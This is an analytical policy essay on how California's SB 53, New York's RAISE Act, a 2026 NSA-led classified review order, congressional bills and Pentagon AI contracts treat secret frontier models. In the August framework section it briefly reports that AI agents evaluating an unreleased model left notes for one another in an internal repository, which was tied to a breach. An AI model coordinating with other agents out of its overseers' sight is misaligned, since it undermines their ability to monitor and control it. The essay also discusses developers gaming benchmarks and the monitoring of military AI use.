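Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 when necessary to protect US national security, public safety, trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This rule is better for overseers than section 5(d), because readers can see a redaction and usually learn the reason for it, and the redacted text still exists if a court later asks for it. But the developer doesn't have to show the full text to the state, and the act doesn't assign anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

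Developers may redact only the documents they publish, namely the safety framework and the transparency reports. The act gives no similar right for the confidential risk summaries and incident reports that go to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer that wants to keep national-security information out of those filings has to rely on section 5(d) or federal law.

From 2027 the state office will publish an annual report on incidents, without company names, and must leave out anything that would compromise national security. It must also "strongly consider" national security before passing incident reports to the Legislature or other agencies.

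### What is left, and whether the state can inspect it

A developer that does secret government work otherwise keeps its duties on frameworks, internal-use summaries and incident reports. It must publish and follow its framework, which must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. A large developer that breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue that makes it "large". Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

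SB 53 gives no state body the power to enter a developer's premises, demand its files or test its models. The European Commission, by contrast, can evaluate a model. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the material it receives. The Attorney General can ask for documents in a lawsuit and can use any investigative powers that other California laws provide, because SB 53 leaves those powers intact.

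California could also stop receiving incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting scheme as a substitute if the scheme's standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal scheme then meets California's incident rules by following the federal ones, and the federal scheme doesn't have to provide for sharing any information with the state.

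### Why a classified derivative is still a frontier model

A developer can't remove a model from SB 53's coverage by retraining it, because the act's count of operations includes later training. If a company trains a base model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to adapt it to intelligence work, the adapted version counts as 3.02 × 10^26, well above the threshold. The *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, from the law firm Nelson Mullins, adds that once a company qualifies as a frontier developer for a model, it keeps its duties for that model even if it later uses less computing power.

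Further training can also make a model a frontier model, because its operations are added to those of the base model. A base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, but it becomes one after another 2 × 10^25 operations of training.

In distillation, a developer trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one. Training the smaller model may take far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the definition does not clearly count the larger model's training compute toward that total. A company could distil a frontier model into a compact version for an air-gapped network, and that version might well fall outside the act while keeping many of the original's abilities.

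Developers also have some control over when a derivative model needs its own transparency report. Reports are required for new and "substantially modified" models, and each large developer sets out in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Treating the removal of a model's refusals as a minor change would stretch the term, but the state could object only if it knew about the change.

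### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments made the act much more like SB 53. They removed the requirement for an annual independent audit, the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the protections for employees and contractors who reported dangers, and the coverage of models distilled from frontier models.

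| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a federal contract | The act gives way | No such clause |
| Lawful federal activity | Not a catastrophic risk | Same |
| Supply mainly for evaluation | Not deployment | Same |
| Redaction for US national security | Allowed in published documents | Same |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act |
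| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incident reports under a federal substitute scheme | No copy to the state | Copy to the state |
| Location of the model | No express limit | At least partly in New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to inspect | None in the act | None in the act |

The loss of the annual audit probably matters most for secret work. An auditor reviewing compliance inside a company would have had some chance of noticing a model without a report, even though the published version of the audit could have been redacted.

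Unlike California's law, New York's has no contract clause, but its geographical limit may offset much of the added strictness. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The act doesn't cover a model that a company trains in California and delivers to an agency in Virginia, even if New Yorkers use the company's chatbot every day.

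Large developers register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services by filing a disclosure statement. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. The company must renew the statement every two years and file a new one whenever a frontier model changes ownership. It would therefore have to file again if an agency bought a model outright, though it wouldn't have to give the reason for the new filing.

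New York's office has a general power to make rules that California's lacks. It may consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. For instance, it could ask each developer for a confidential count of its frontier models, including any that only governments use. That would be the simplest way for either state to learn that hidden models exist. A developer or the federal government might challenge such a rule, and the outcome would depend on how far a state may regulate federal contractors.

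### Intergovernmental immunity

The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law superior to state law. Courts have derived the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity from it, which stops states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it. The doctrine goes back to 1819, when the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on the Bank of the United States. It also protects federal contractors, but much less than it protects the government itself.

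If the doctrine already excused developers from reporting on federal work, section 5(d) would change nothing, and New York's law would have the same gap even without a similar provision. The main cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and concern nuclear waste and immigration detention.

In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), which later rulings cite as Movassaghi, the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law governing the cleanup of a single site, a former rocket and nuclear laboratory near Los Angeles where a reactor partly melted down in 1959. The federal Department of Energy had hired Boeing to clean up the radioactive contamination to a standard suitable for parks, industry or suburban homes. California then passed the law, which required the land to be safe for subsistence farmers living entirely on what they grew there. Cleaning the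 groundwater to that standard could have taken 50,000 years. The court ruled against the law because it replaced the federal government's instructions to its own contractor, and because it treated the site more harshly than others in the state.

In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled eight to three against California over its ban on private detention centres. The federal immigration agency ICE relied on these centres for almost all its detention in the state, so the ban would have forced it to change its whole operation. The court distinguished state laws that only make federal work more expensive, which are usually valid, from laws that control how the government does its work or whom it hires. For example, a state can tax federal contractors or set the price of the milk they sell to the army, but it can't require a federal building contractor to get a state licence.

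States seem to be allowed to impose a duty to report. The ruling discusses a 1990 Supreme Court case about North Dakota, which made out-of-state suppliers report the alcohol they sold to a military base. All nine justices accepted the reporting rule, while four would have struck down a rule about labels on the bottles. Their reasons differed, and one relied on the Constitution's special provision for alcohol, so the case doesn't establish that state reporting rules are always allowed. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly require information from the supplier and leave the agency free to buy and use what it likes. They also apply to all frontier developers, with or without federal contracts, so they don't discriminate.

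A later case about a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, also helps the states. Washington passed health standards for the privately owned centre and gave its inspectors the right to visit unannounced. In *The GEO Group v. Inslee* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the standards regulated the contractor, GEO, and not the government, and noted that GEO's federal contract required the company to obey state law. State inspectors tried three times from September 2025 to investigate complaints about drinking water, but an ICE officer at the centre refused them entry to the secure areas each time.

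GEO argued that its contract gave ICE control over access, and it signed a new contract during the lawsuit to support this argument. In July 2026, a federal trial judge in the Western District of Washington rejected the argument in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Ferguson* (2026). The judge wrote that federal law displaces state law when Congress intends it to, which requires "Congressional intent, not a contract". The state was therefore likely to win access to the areas that GEO ran. But the judge accepted that GEO needed ICE's clearance before letting inspectors into ICE's own offices or giving them ICE's information, including its records on detainees.

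If courts treated AI developers the same way, a confidentiality term in a federal contract wouldn't normally excuse a developer from state law. California's section 5(d) would then exempt more than the Constitution requires. The Supreme Court said in 1982 that if federal contractors are to have wider immunity, "it is Congress that must take responsibility for the decision", but California's legislature widened it for AI developers.

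The comparison is limited because the Tacoma detention centre's existence is public and clean drinking water doesn't reveal an intelligence method. If a state required a developer to disclose that a spy agency had a new hacking model, the agency could argue that the state was interfering with the operation itself, as in the Boeing case. That argument would be fairly strong for a covert tool but weak for an office assistant at the same agency. A developer's test results might also be the agency's information, like ICE's detainee records, if the agency had supplied the data or run the tests.

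The law may also change. In its petition to the Supreme Court over the inspection law, GEO Group (2026) accused Washington State of "micromanaging" federal work while exempting the state's own detention facilities. In a petition about detainees' wages, GEO Group (2026) wrote that three other federal appeals courts had endorsed the kind of arguments that the Ninth Circuit rejected. The Trump administration similarly argues against state inspections, saying that states have no authority to regulate federal facilities, as News From The States' *States fight to inspect federal immigrant detention facilities* (2026) reports. New York is in the Second Circuit, which doesn't have to follow the Ninth. In 1985 the Second Circuit wrote that enforcing a state rule against a contractor can have the same effect as enforcing it against the government.

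The Supreme Court declined to hear either of GEO's cases in December 2026, according to MyNorthwest's *Tacoma ICE detainee wage case* (2026), which leaves the rulings in place but doesn't mean that the Court agrees with them. A few weeks earlier, the federal government had bought the Tacoma centre for $453 million, which raises doubts about whether the state can still enforce its rules there, as Focal News' *Supreme Court Lets Washington Regulate Tacoma ICE Detention Center* (2026) notes. An agency could similarly buy a copy of an AI model's weights and run it on its own computers. The developer would remain subject to state law, but the state would have a much weaker claim to ask how the agency used its copy.

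### A prototype for an intelligence agency, duty by duty

A hypothetical large developer in San Francisco has a research office in Manhattan. Staff in both cities adapt its base model for a US intelligence agency, for a total of 3.02 × 10^26 operations. The company delivers the adapted model only to the agency, as a one-year prototype. The contract forbids the company to reveal the model's existence outside the federal government. At this stage of the example, the agency hasn't classified anything.

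The company must already publish a safety framework in both states because of its other models. The framework doesn't have to name the prototype, so publishing it doesn't conflict with the contract. But the company also has to follow the framework when it handles the prototype. If the company has promised an outside test before every deployment and the contract bars outside testers, California's law releases it from that promise, but New York's doesn't.

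While the agency is mainly evaluating the model, the company hasn't deployed it and owes no transparency report in either state. Once the agency's analysts use the model for their daily work, a report is due. In California, section 5(d) then removes the duty, because any report would reveal the model. In New York, the company has to publish a report but can black out the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments if national security requires this. Even a heavily redacted report would show that the model exists, so the company would have to claim immunity to avoid publishing one.

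*Summaries of internal-use risk.* Neither act defines internal use. The company's staff use the model while they adapt and test it, and if the company assesses the catastrophic risk of that use, it must give both states a summary. The agency's use of the model on its own network probably isn't the company's internal use. A prototype that the agency is evaluating there can therefore be neither deployed nor in internal use. Section 5(d) would remove anything that revealed the model from California's summary, but New York would be entitled to that information in confidence.

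Suppose the agency loses control of the model, which gets into a hospital's network and causes a patient's death. Both acts treat a loss of control that causes a death as a critical safety incident. The exclusion for lawful federal activity doesn't help the company, because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which this type of incident doesn't depend on. The company should report the incident to New York within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it happened. It should report to California within 15 days, unless doing so would breach its federal contract. If more deaths are imminent, both acts require the company to alert an appropriate authority, possibly a federal one, within 24 hours. But the company can't report the incident if the agency doesn't tell it what happened.

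SB 53 would normally protect a safety engineer in San Francisco who told the Attorney General that she thought the prototype was dangerous. The contract's secrecy term probably removes that protection, though she could still go to a federal authority or try to rely on the older state law. The RAISE Act would not protect her colleague in Manhattan even without the secrecy term.

*The disclosure statement.* The company files one in New York and none in California. The prototype doesn't appear in it.

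Both acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The contract requires the company to keep quiet, but not to lie. If the company tells the public that outside experts have tested all its frontier models when none have tested the prototype, it may have broken the law in both states. Of the duties in the acts, this is the one a secrecy clause is least likely to remove. A regulator could use it by asking a developer whether its published reports cover all its frontier models. The developer could refuse to answer, but it would take a legal risk by saying yes if the reports left a model out.

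If the agency classifies the model's existence, federal law forbids the company to tell either state. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law as well as to contracts. New York's act has no such provision, but the Supremacy Clause has the same effect. Section 5(d) therefore makes the most difference for federal work that is confidential but unclassified, where no official has had to decide that disclosure would damage national security.

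## Classified review of frontier models by US security agencies

California and New York rely on what developers write about their own models. The federal government can now test some of those models itself, but it has no duty to share its findings with the states. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the leading role in these reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. In August the administration and the leading AI companies agreed on a framework for the reviews, and the administration decided not to publish it.

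### What the order says

The text of the order is public in the Federal Register, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework through which developers can hand over models early.

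The review starts with benchmarking, in which testers give different models the same fixed set of tasks and compare the results. The tasks presumably include finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, but the order gives no examples and classifies the whole process. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model did.

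The agencies then set a threshold for hacking ability, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, though commentators tend to assume both.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that draft hours before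 he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The government's access comes with "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. In context, these terms mainly restrict the government, because they protect a company's unreleased model against leaks and theft. The order does not require the developer to keep quiet about a review, but an agency could still ask for this in the access agreement.

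Section 3(c) adds that the section doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models. Agencies can't use section 3 as their legal basis for a licence, but the provision doesn't ban licensing, and the order leaves their other powers unchanged.

The 30 days count back from a model's release to trusted partners, which never happens if the developer keeps the model for internal use or supplies it only to an intelligence agency. The order's threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service points to other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

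### How voluntary is it?

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA assigns the label using a classified benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest, and the order gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court. But the order attaches no legal duty to the label. The NSA would also struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a company that declines the program mostly risks being labeled after release, when the NSA can use the model like any other customer.

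The better evidence of pressure on developers comes from outside the order. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes mandatory approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. A developer that has seen a competitor forced to suspend access to a model will probably be more reluctant to refuse a voluntary review.

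The reviewing agencies also have an interest in using the models. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs the security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA may therefore want a model because it finds the model dangerously good at hacking. The order's terms on "use" could stop the agency from using a review copy as a working tool, but outsiders can't read the agreements.

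### The August framework, as reported

SiliconANGLE published *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* on 3 August 2026. The next day, according to Nolan's Fortune newsletter *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the arrangement. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The details below come from her sources and from other press reports she cites, so some could be wrong.

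The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The order's criteria depend on hacking ability alone. The framework could therefore consider more dangers than the order, such as biological weapons, but cover fewer kinds of model.

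A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, not a single agency. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes some sense, because further training can change a model's abilities and soon make an earlier test out of date. But by then a company may have used the model in-house for months, and the review would come too late to prevent an accident during that time. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach, for example, to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, Nolan reports.

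During the review, the submitted models are kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan also quotes the news site Axios as reporting that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which she tentatively takes to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, this could be the most valuable part of the framework, since it would restrict internal use of a new model for up to a month, and neither California nor New York requires anything similar. But the line could also refer to government employees, which would fit the order's focus on insider risk. Even if Nolan is right, the limit would achieve little if it applied only to the submitted copy and staff could keep working with another one.

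Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. The order doesn't exclude them from benchmarking, and the NSA can download and test them after release without anyone's permission. But the framework seems to give up the chance to examine them before release, when it matters most, because a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to volunteer for review. Some American open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

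There is no sign that the administration has since released the framework. Instead, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) publicly signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). There is no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

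These auditors could learn more about unreleased models than any state office does. But the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. He is well placed either to arrange clearances for auditors who come across a classified project or to keep them away from it.

### What other overseers can tell

The federal government probably sees more frontier models before release than it did a year ago. Under earlier agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't cover all the frontier companies. Google and Meta also attended the August meeting. The NSA has far more experience of real hacking than NIST.

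The order creates no channel for the reviewers to share their findings with state regulators. Section 2 lists state authorities as possible users of covered frontier models, along with rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. California's government could therefore use a covered model to look for weaknesses in its own networks without being told what the NSA thinks the model could do to them. Congress has only slightly better access. Some committees can ask for classified information, but most members can't see it, and the order doesn't require the agencies to report to Congress.

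Suppose two companies release similar models. The NSA tested one and found that it could take over a water utility's control systems, and the developer added safeguards against this. The other company declined the review. The two companies' public reports could look much the same, so a regulator comparing them couldn't tell which model the NSA had tested or which had needed a fix. The regulator also couldn't tell whether a tested model had passed or had done badly and been released anyway, since the order gives the NSA no power to stop a release.

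The order doesn't require all of this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process, but not the framework or the names of the covered models. Keeping the names secret would be awkward, since hospitals and banks are supposed to get access to those models. An official has to identify damage from disclosure to classify a document, but not to leave it unpublished.

### Could a developer cite a secret review to say less?

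A developer would have a weak legal argument if it claimed that an NSA review exempted its model from state reporting laws. The order doesn't mention those laws, and a voluntary programme created by executive order has no obvious power to override a state statute. The nondisclosure terms seem to protect the developer, so it could hardly argue that they prevent it from disclosing information.

If the NSA tells a company how its model scored on a classified benchmark, the company can't pass the score on to California, even if state law requires it. The company's own tests don't become classified just because the NSA ran similar ones. If its engineers found in March that a model could break into hospital networks, and the NSA confirmed this in April, the company can still report the March result.

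This gives a developer a reason not to run the March test. It could leave the most sensitive hacking tests to the NSA, then give the state a risk summary that contains no false statements but little about hacking. State law would make this harder by requiring the developer to follow a safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and could rely on government testing there too.

If the access agreement counts as a federal contract and bars the developer from mentioning the review, the developer could invoke the clause on conflicting contracts in California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause. The review itself doesn't trigger a transparency report in either state, because the government receives the model mainly for testing.

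Developers would probably use a secret review informally. A company representative might tell a state official that the country's best hackers have examined the model, and the official, who has a small staff and no security clearance, might stop asking questions. The official might not realise that the review lasted at most a month, may have covered only hacking, and could have had bad results. No developer seems to have made this argument publicly. A regulator who heard it could still ask for the company's own test results, which the review doesn't replace.

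### The case for secret benchmarks, and the objections

If the NSA published the tasks in its hacking benchmark, a developer could train a model on them, or they could end up in training data by accident, and a high score would no longer be good evidence of the model's general ability. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also aim for a score just below it. A realistic benchmark may include unfixed flaws, so publishing it could give attackers a list of targets, and the NSA's choice of tasks could show foreign governments which attacks it knows about. Companies are also more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep quiet about it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the programme itself could attract attackers, because it concentrates model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems.

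These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the detailed results, but much weaker reasons to hide who runs the reviews, which kinds of model qualify for review, or what happens when a model does badly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules on advanced AI, made roughly this complaint about the August framework. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post quoted by Nolan. This is an objection to hidden rules, and it is compatible with keeping a benchmark secret. In September, ARI (2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the companies' models could do. They asked for mandatory independent audits because companies can limit what their voluntary commitments cover.

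Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, dislikes the framework for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks it will be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy, and calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He is wrong on paper, since the order authorises no licensing, but the suspension of Anthropic's model makes his description more plausible. His point about arbitrariness is also strong. If officials haven't defined "national-security risk", they could treat two similar models differently, and neither company could appeal to a published rule.

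Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could publish more than the NSA, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. NIST is a civilian agency, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the public no view of the testing. Trahan's goal would therefore require a duty to publish as well as a different agency. A new civilian office would also need years to match the NSA's knowledge of hacking, unless the NSA kept running the tests and shared the results with that office.

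### Three bills for civilian oversight

Members of Congress have proposed three alternatives, but none had become law as of early December 2026. Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

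The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

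For secret models, the SAFE AI Act's approach looks the most promising. An evaluator who works on site is more likely to notice an unexplained project than one who reads reports, and a federal employee can get a clearance more easily than a state official. Testing before internal deployment would also cover models that never go through the NSA's voluntary review. A licence that applies only on release would not cover a model that a developer never releases, and might not cover one that it supplies only to an agency, depending on how the law defined "release".

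It is unclear whether any of the bills would cover a classified model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act's outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Neither this announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions classified models, government contracts or national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military command and similar work. The announcement promises "strong government oversight and due process" but does not address what would happen if an intelligence agency refused to let an evaluator in. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

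The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows more precisely how a federal law could treat secret work, although the revised bill may treat it differently. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the July version with Trahan and four other members, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, but Trahan says they are still talking.

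The July bill's definitions do not exempt classified models, federal contracts or national security systems. But they contain the same two limits as the state laws, one for lawful federal activity and one for supply for evaluation, so a year-long government prototype could raise the same dispute under federal law as it does in California.

The definitions also apply only to models made available or used "in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer might argue that a model for a spy agency isn't in commerce. That argument would be difficult to make if the agency paid for the model and the company delivered it across a state line.

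In other ways the July text is stricter than California's law. A large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and the developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. Loss of control of a frontier model and theft of its weights both count as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. If a foreign spy copied a classified derivative from an agency's server, the theft would fit the definition, but the developer would have to learn of it from the agency.

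Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by a licensed verification organisation. Before licensing an organisation, the Commerce Department would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. The bill doesn't list the ability to obtain security clearances among these requirements, so an organisation could qualify for a licence and still be unable to access a developer's most secret model.

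Redaction would work better under the July bill than under the state laws. The Commerce Department could set standards for how developers justify their redactions. According to a summary of the bill, PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), developers could keep sensitive material confidential but would still give the regulator unredacted copies. A federal official could then check whether a company had blacked out a real secret or merely an embarrassing test result, which no state official can do at present. The assessment reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records.

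The July bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals through a secure channel. This could matter a great deal for classified work because state attorneys general don't take orders from the President, while the Commerce Department and the NSA both do. An administration that wanted to protect a secret programme could tell both not to examine it. But opting in wouldn't give a state attorney general a security clearance, so she would probably receive nothing that an agency had classified.

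## What classified contracts with AI developers contain

Contracts currently set most of the terms on which the US military uses frontier models. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits issues like surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because the rules are in contracts, few people can read them. The best public view so far came in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for the Department of Defense's contracts with four developers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes what they contain.

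### The July 2025 prototype agreements

The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). Actual spending may be much lower. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the department had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement by about March 2026.

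The announcement didn't say which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department also wouldn't say how, or whether, it had tested the models before choosing them, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The deals are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules, and Poulson explains that the government's main spending website doesn't have to list them.

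Under the agreements, each company builds prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Much of the text that The Intercept quotes is about exchanging information. The department can give the companies test datasets, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies describe how well their models perform, predict what future models will do and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief the department on how US adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings are classified, so a company's staff can learn things about the military use of their model that they can't tell a civilian regulator.

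The companies must also give the department "risk forecasting" about their upcoming models, so that it can "avoid strategic surprise". The department probably gets earlier warning of a dangerous model than any state office does, because it can ask about models that don't exist yet. California receives summaries of risk assessments that a developer has already done.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that such forecasts have had little evidence behind them. She thinks companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and wants independent assessments instead. Her objection applies equally to the summaries sent to California.

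All four agreements describe future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean further training, which would produce derivative models, or only better instructions and software around an unchanged model. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the language casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits on autonomous weapons. The wording is too broad to support that conclusion, because an autonomous system could be a supply drone rather than a weapon.

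Later versions of the contracts add deliverables to those the department ordered in July 2025. The government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so a reader can't tell whether they are a new model, software or a training course.

### OpenAI's amendment for classified networks

The prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks. The Intercept has obtained one contract for this deployment, an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026. In September, the Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

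The amendment lets OpenAI place engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use the system. The engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They are probably the company's best source of information on how the military uses its models.

The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It might cover OpenAI's monitoring of the military, the military's monitoring of the model, or both. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, since their classified agreements may not be among the documents. Secrecy about what the monitoring detects makes sense, but it is harder to see why the public can't know who does it.

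OpenAI has published its own account of the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company doesn't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It says that OpenAI enforces these limits in several ways:

- The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field.
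- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (smaller programs that flag forbidden uses), and can update it.
- OpenAI staff with clearances, including safety researchers, stay involved.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

OpenAI writes that this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. Outsiders can't check this claim because the company has released only snippets of the contract, as The Intercept (2026) complained in March.

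The published snippets are also weaker than OpenAI's summary of them. They allow use for "all lawful purposes" and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department changed its policy, the limit might change too. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the clause, replies that contracts don't usually work that way and that the department can change many of the rules at any time. The text partly supports OpenAI, since it cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control has no date.

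OpenAI and the department added stronger language on surveillance on 2 March, after criticism. It rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers, but includes nothing as clear about information on Americans that the system picks up by accident.

OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the service without a new agreement. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, called this "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public might never hear of such a modification. Poulson found that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking branch, whose commander has also headed the NSA. Almost nobody had noticed that contract, even though it was in a government database. It doesn't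 contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents contains a request for OpenAI to provide a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would refuse the military as rarely as possible. The parties disagree about whether OpenAI accepted this.

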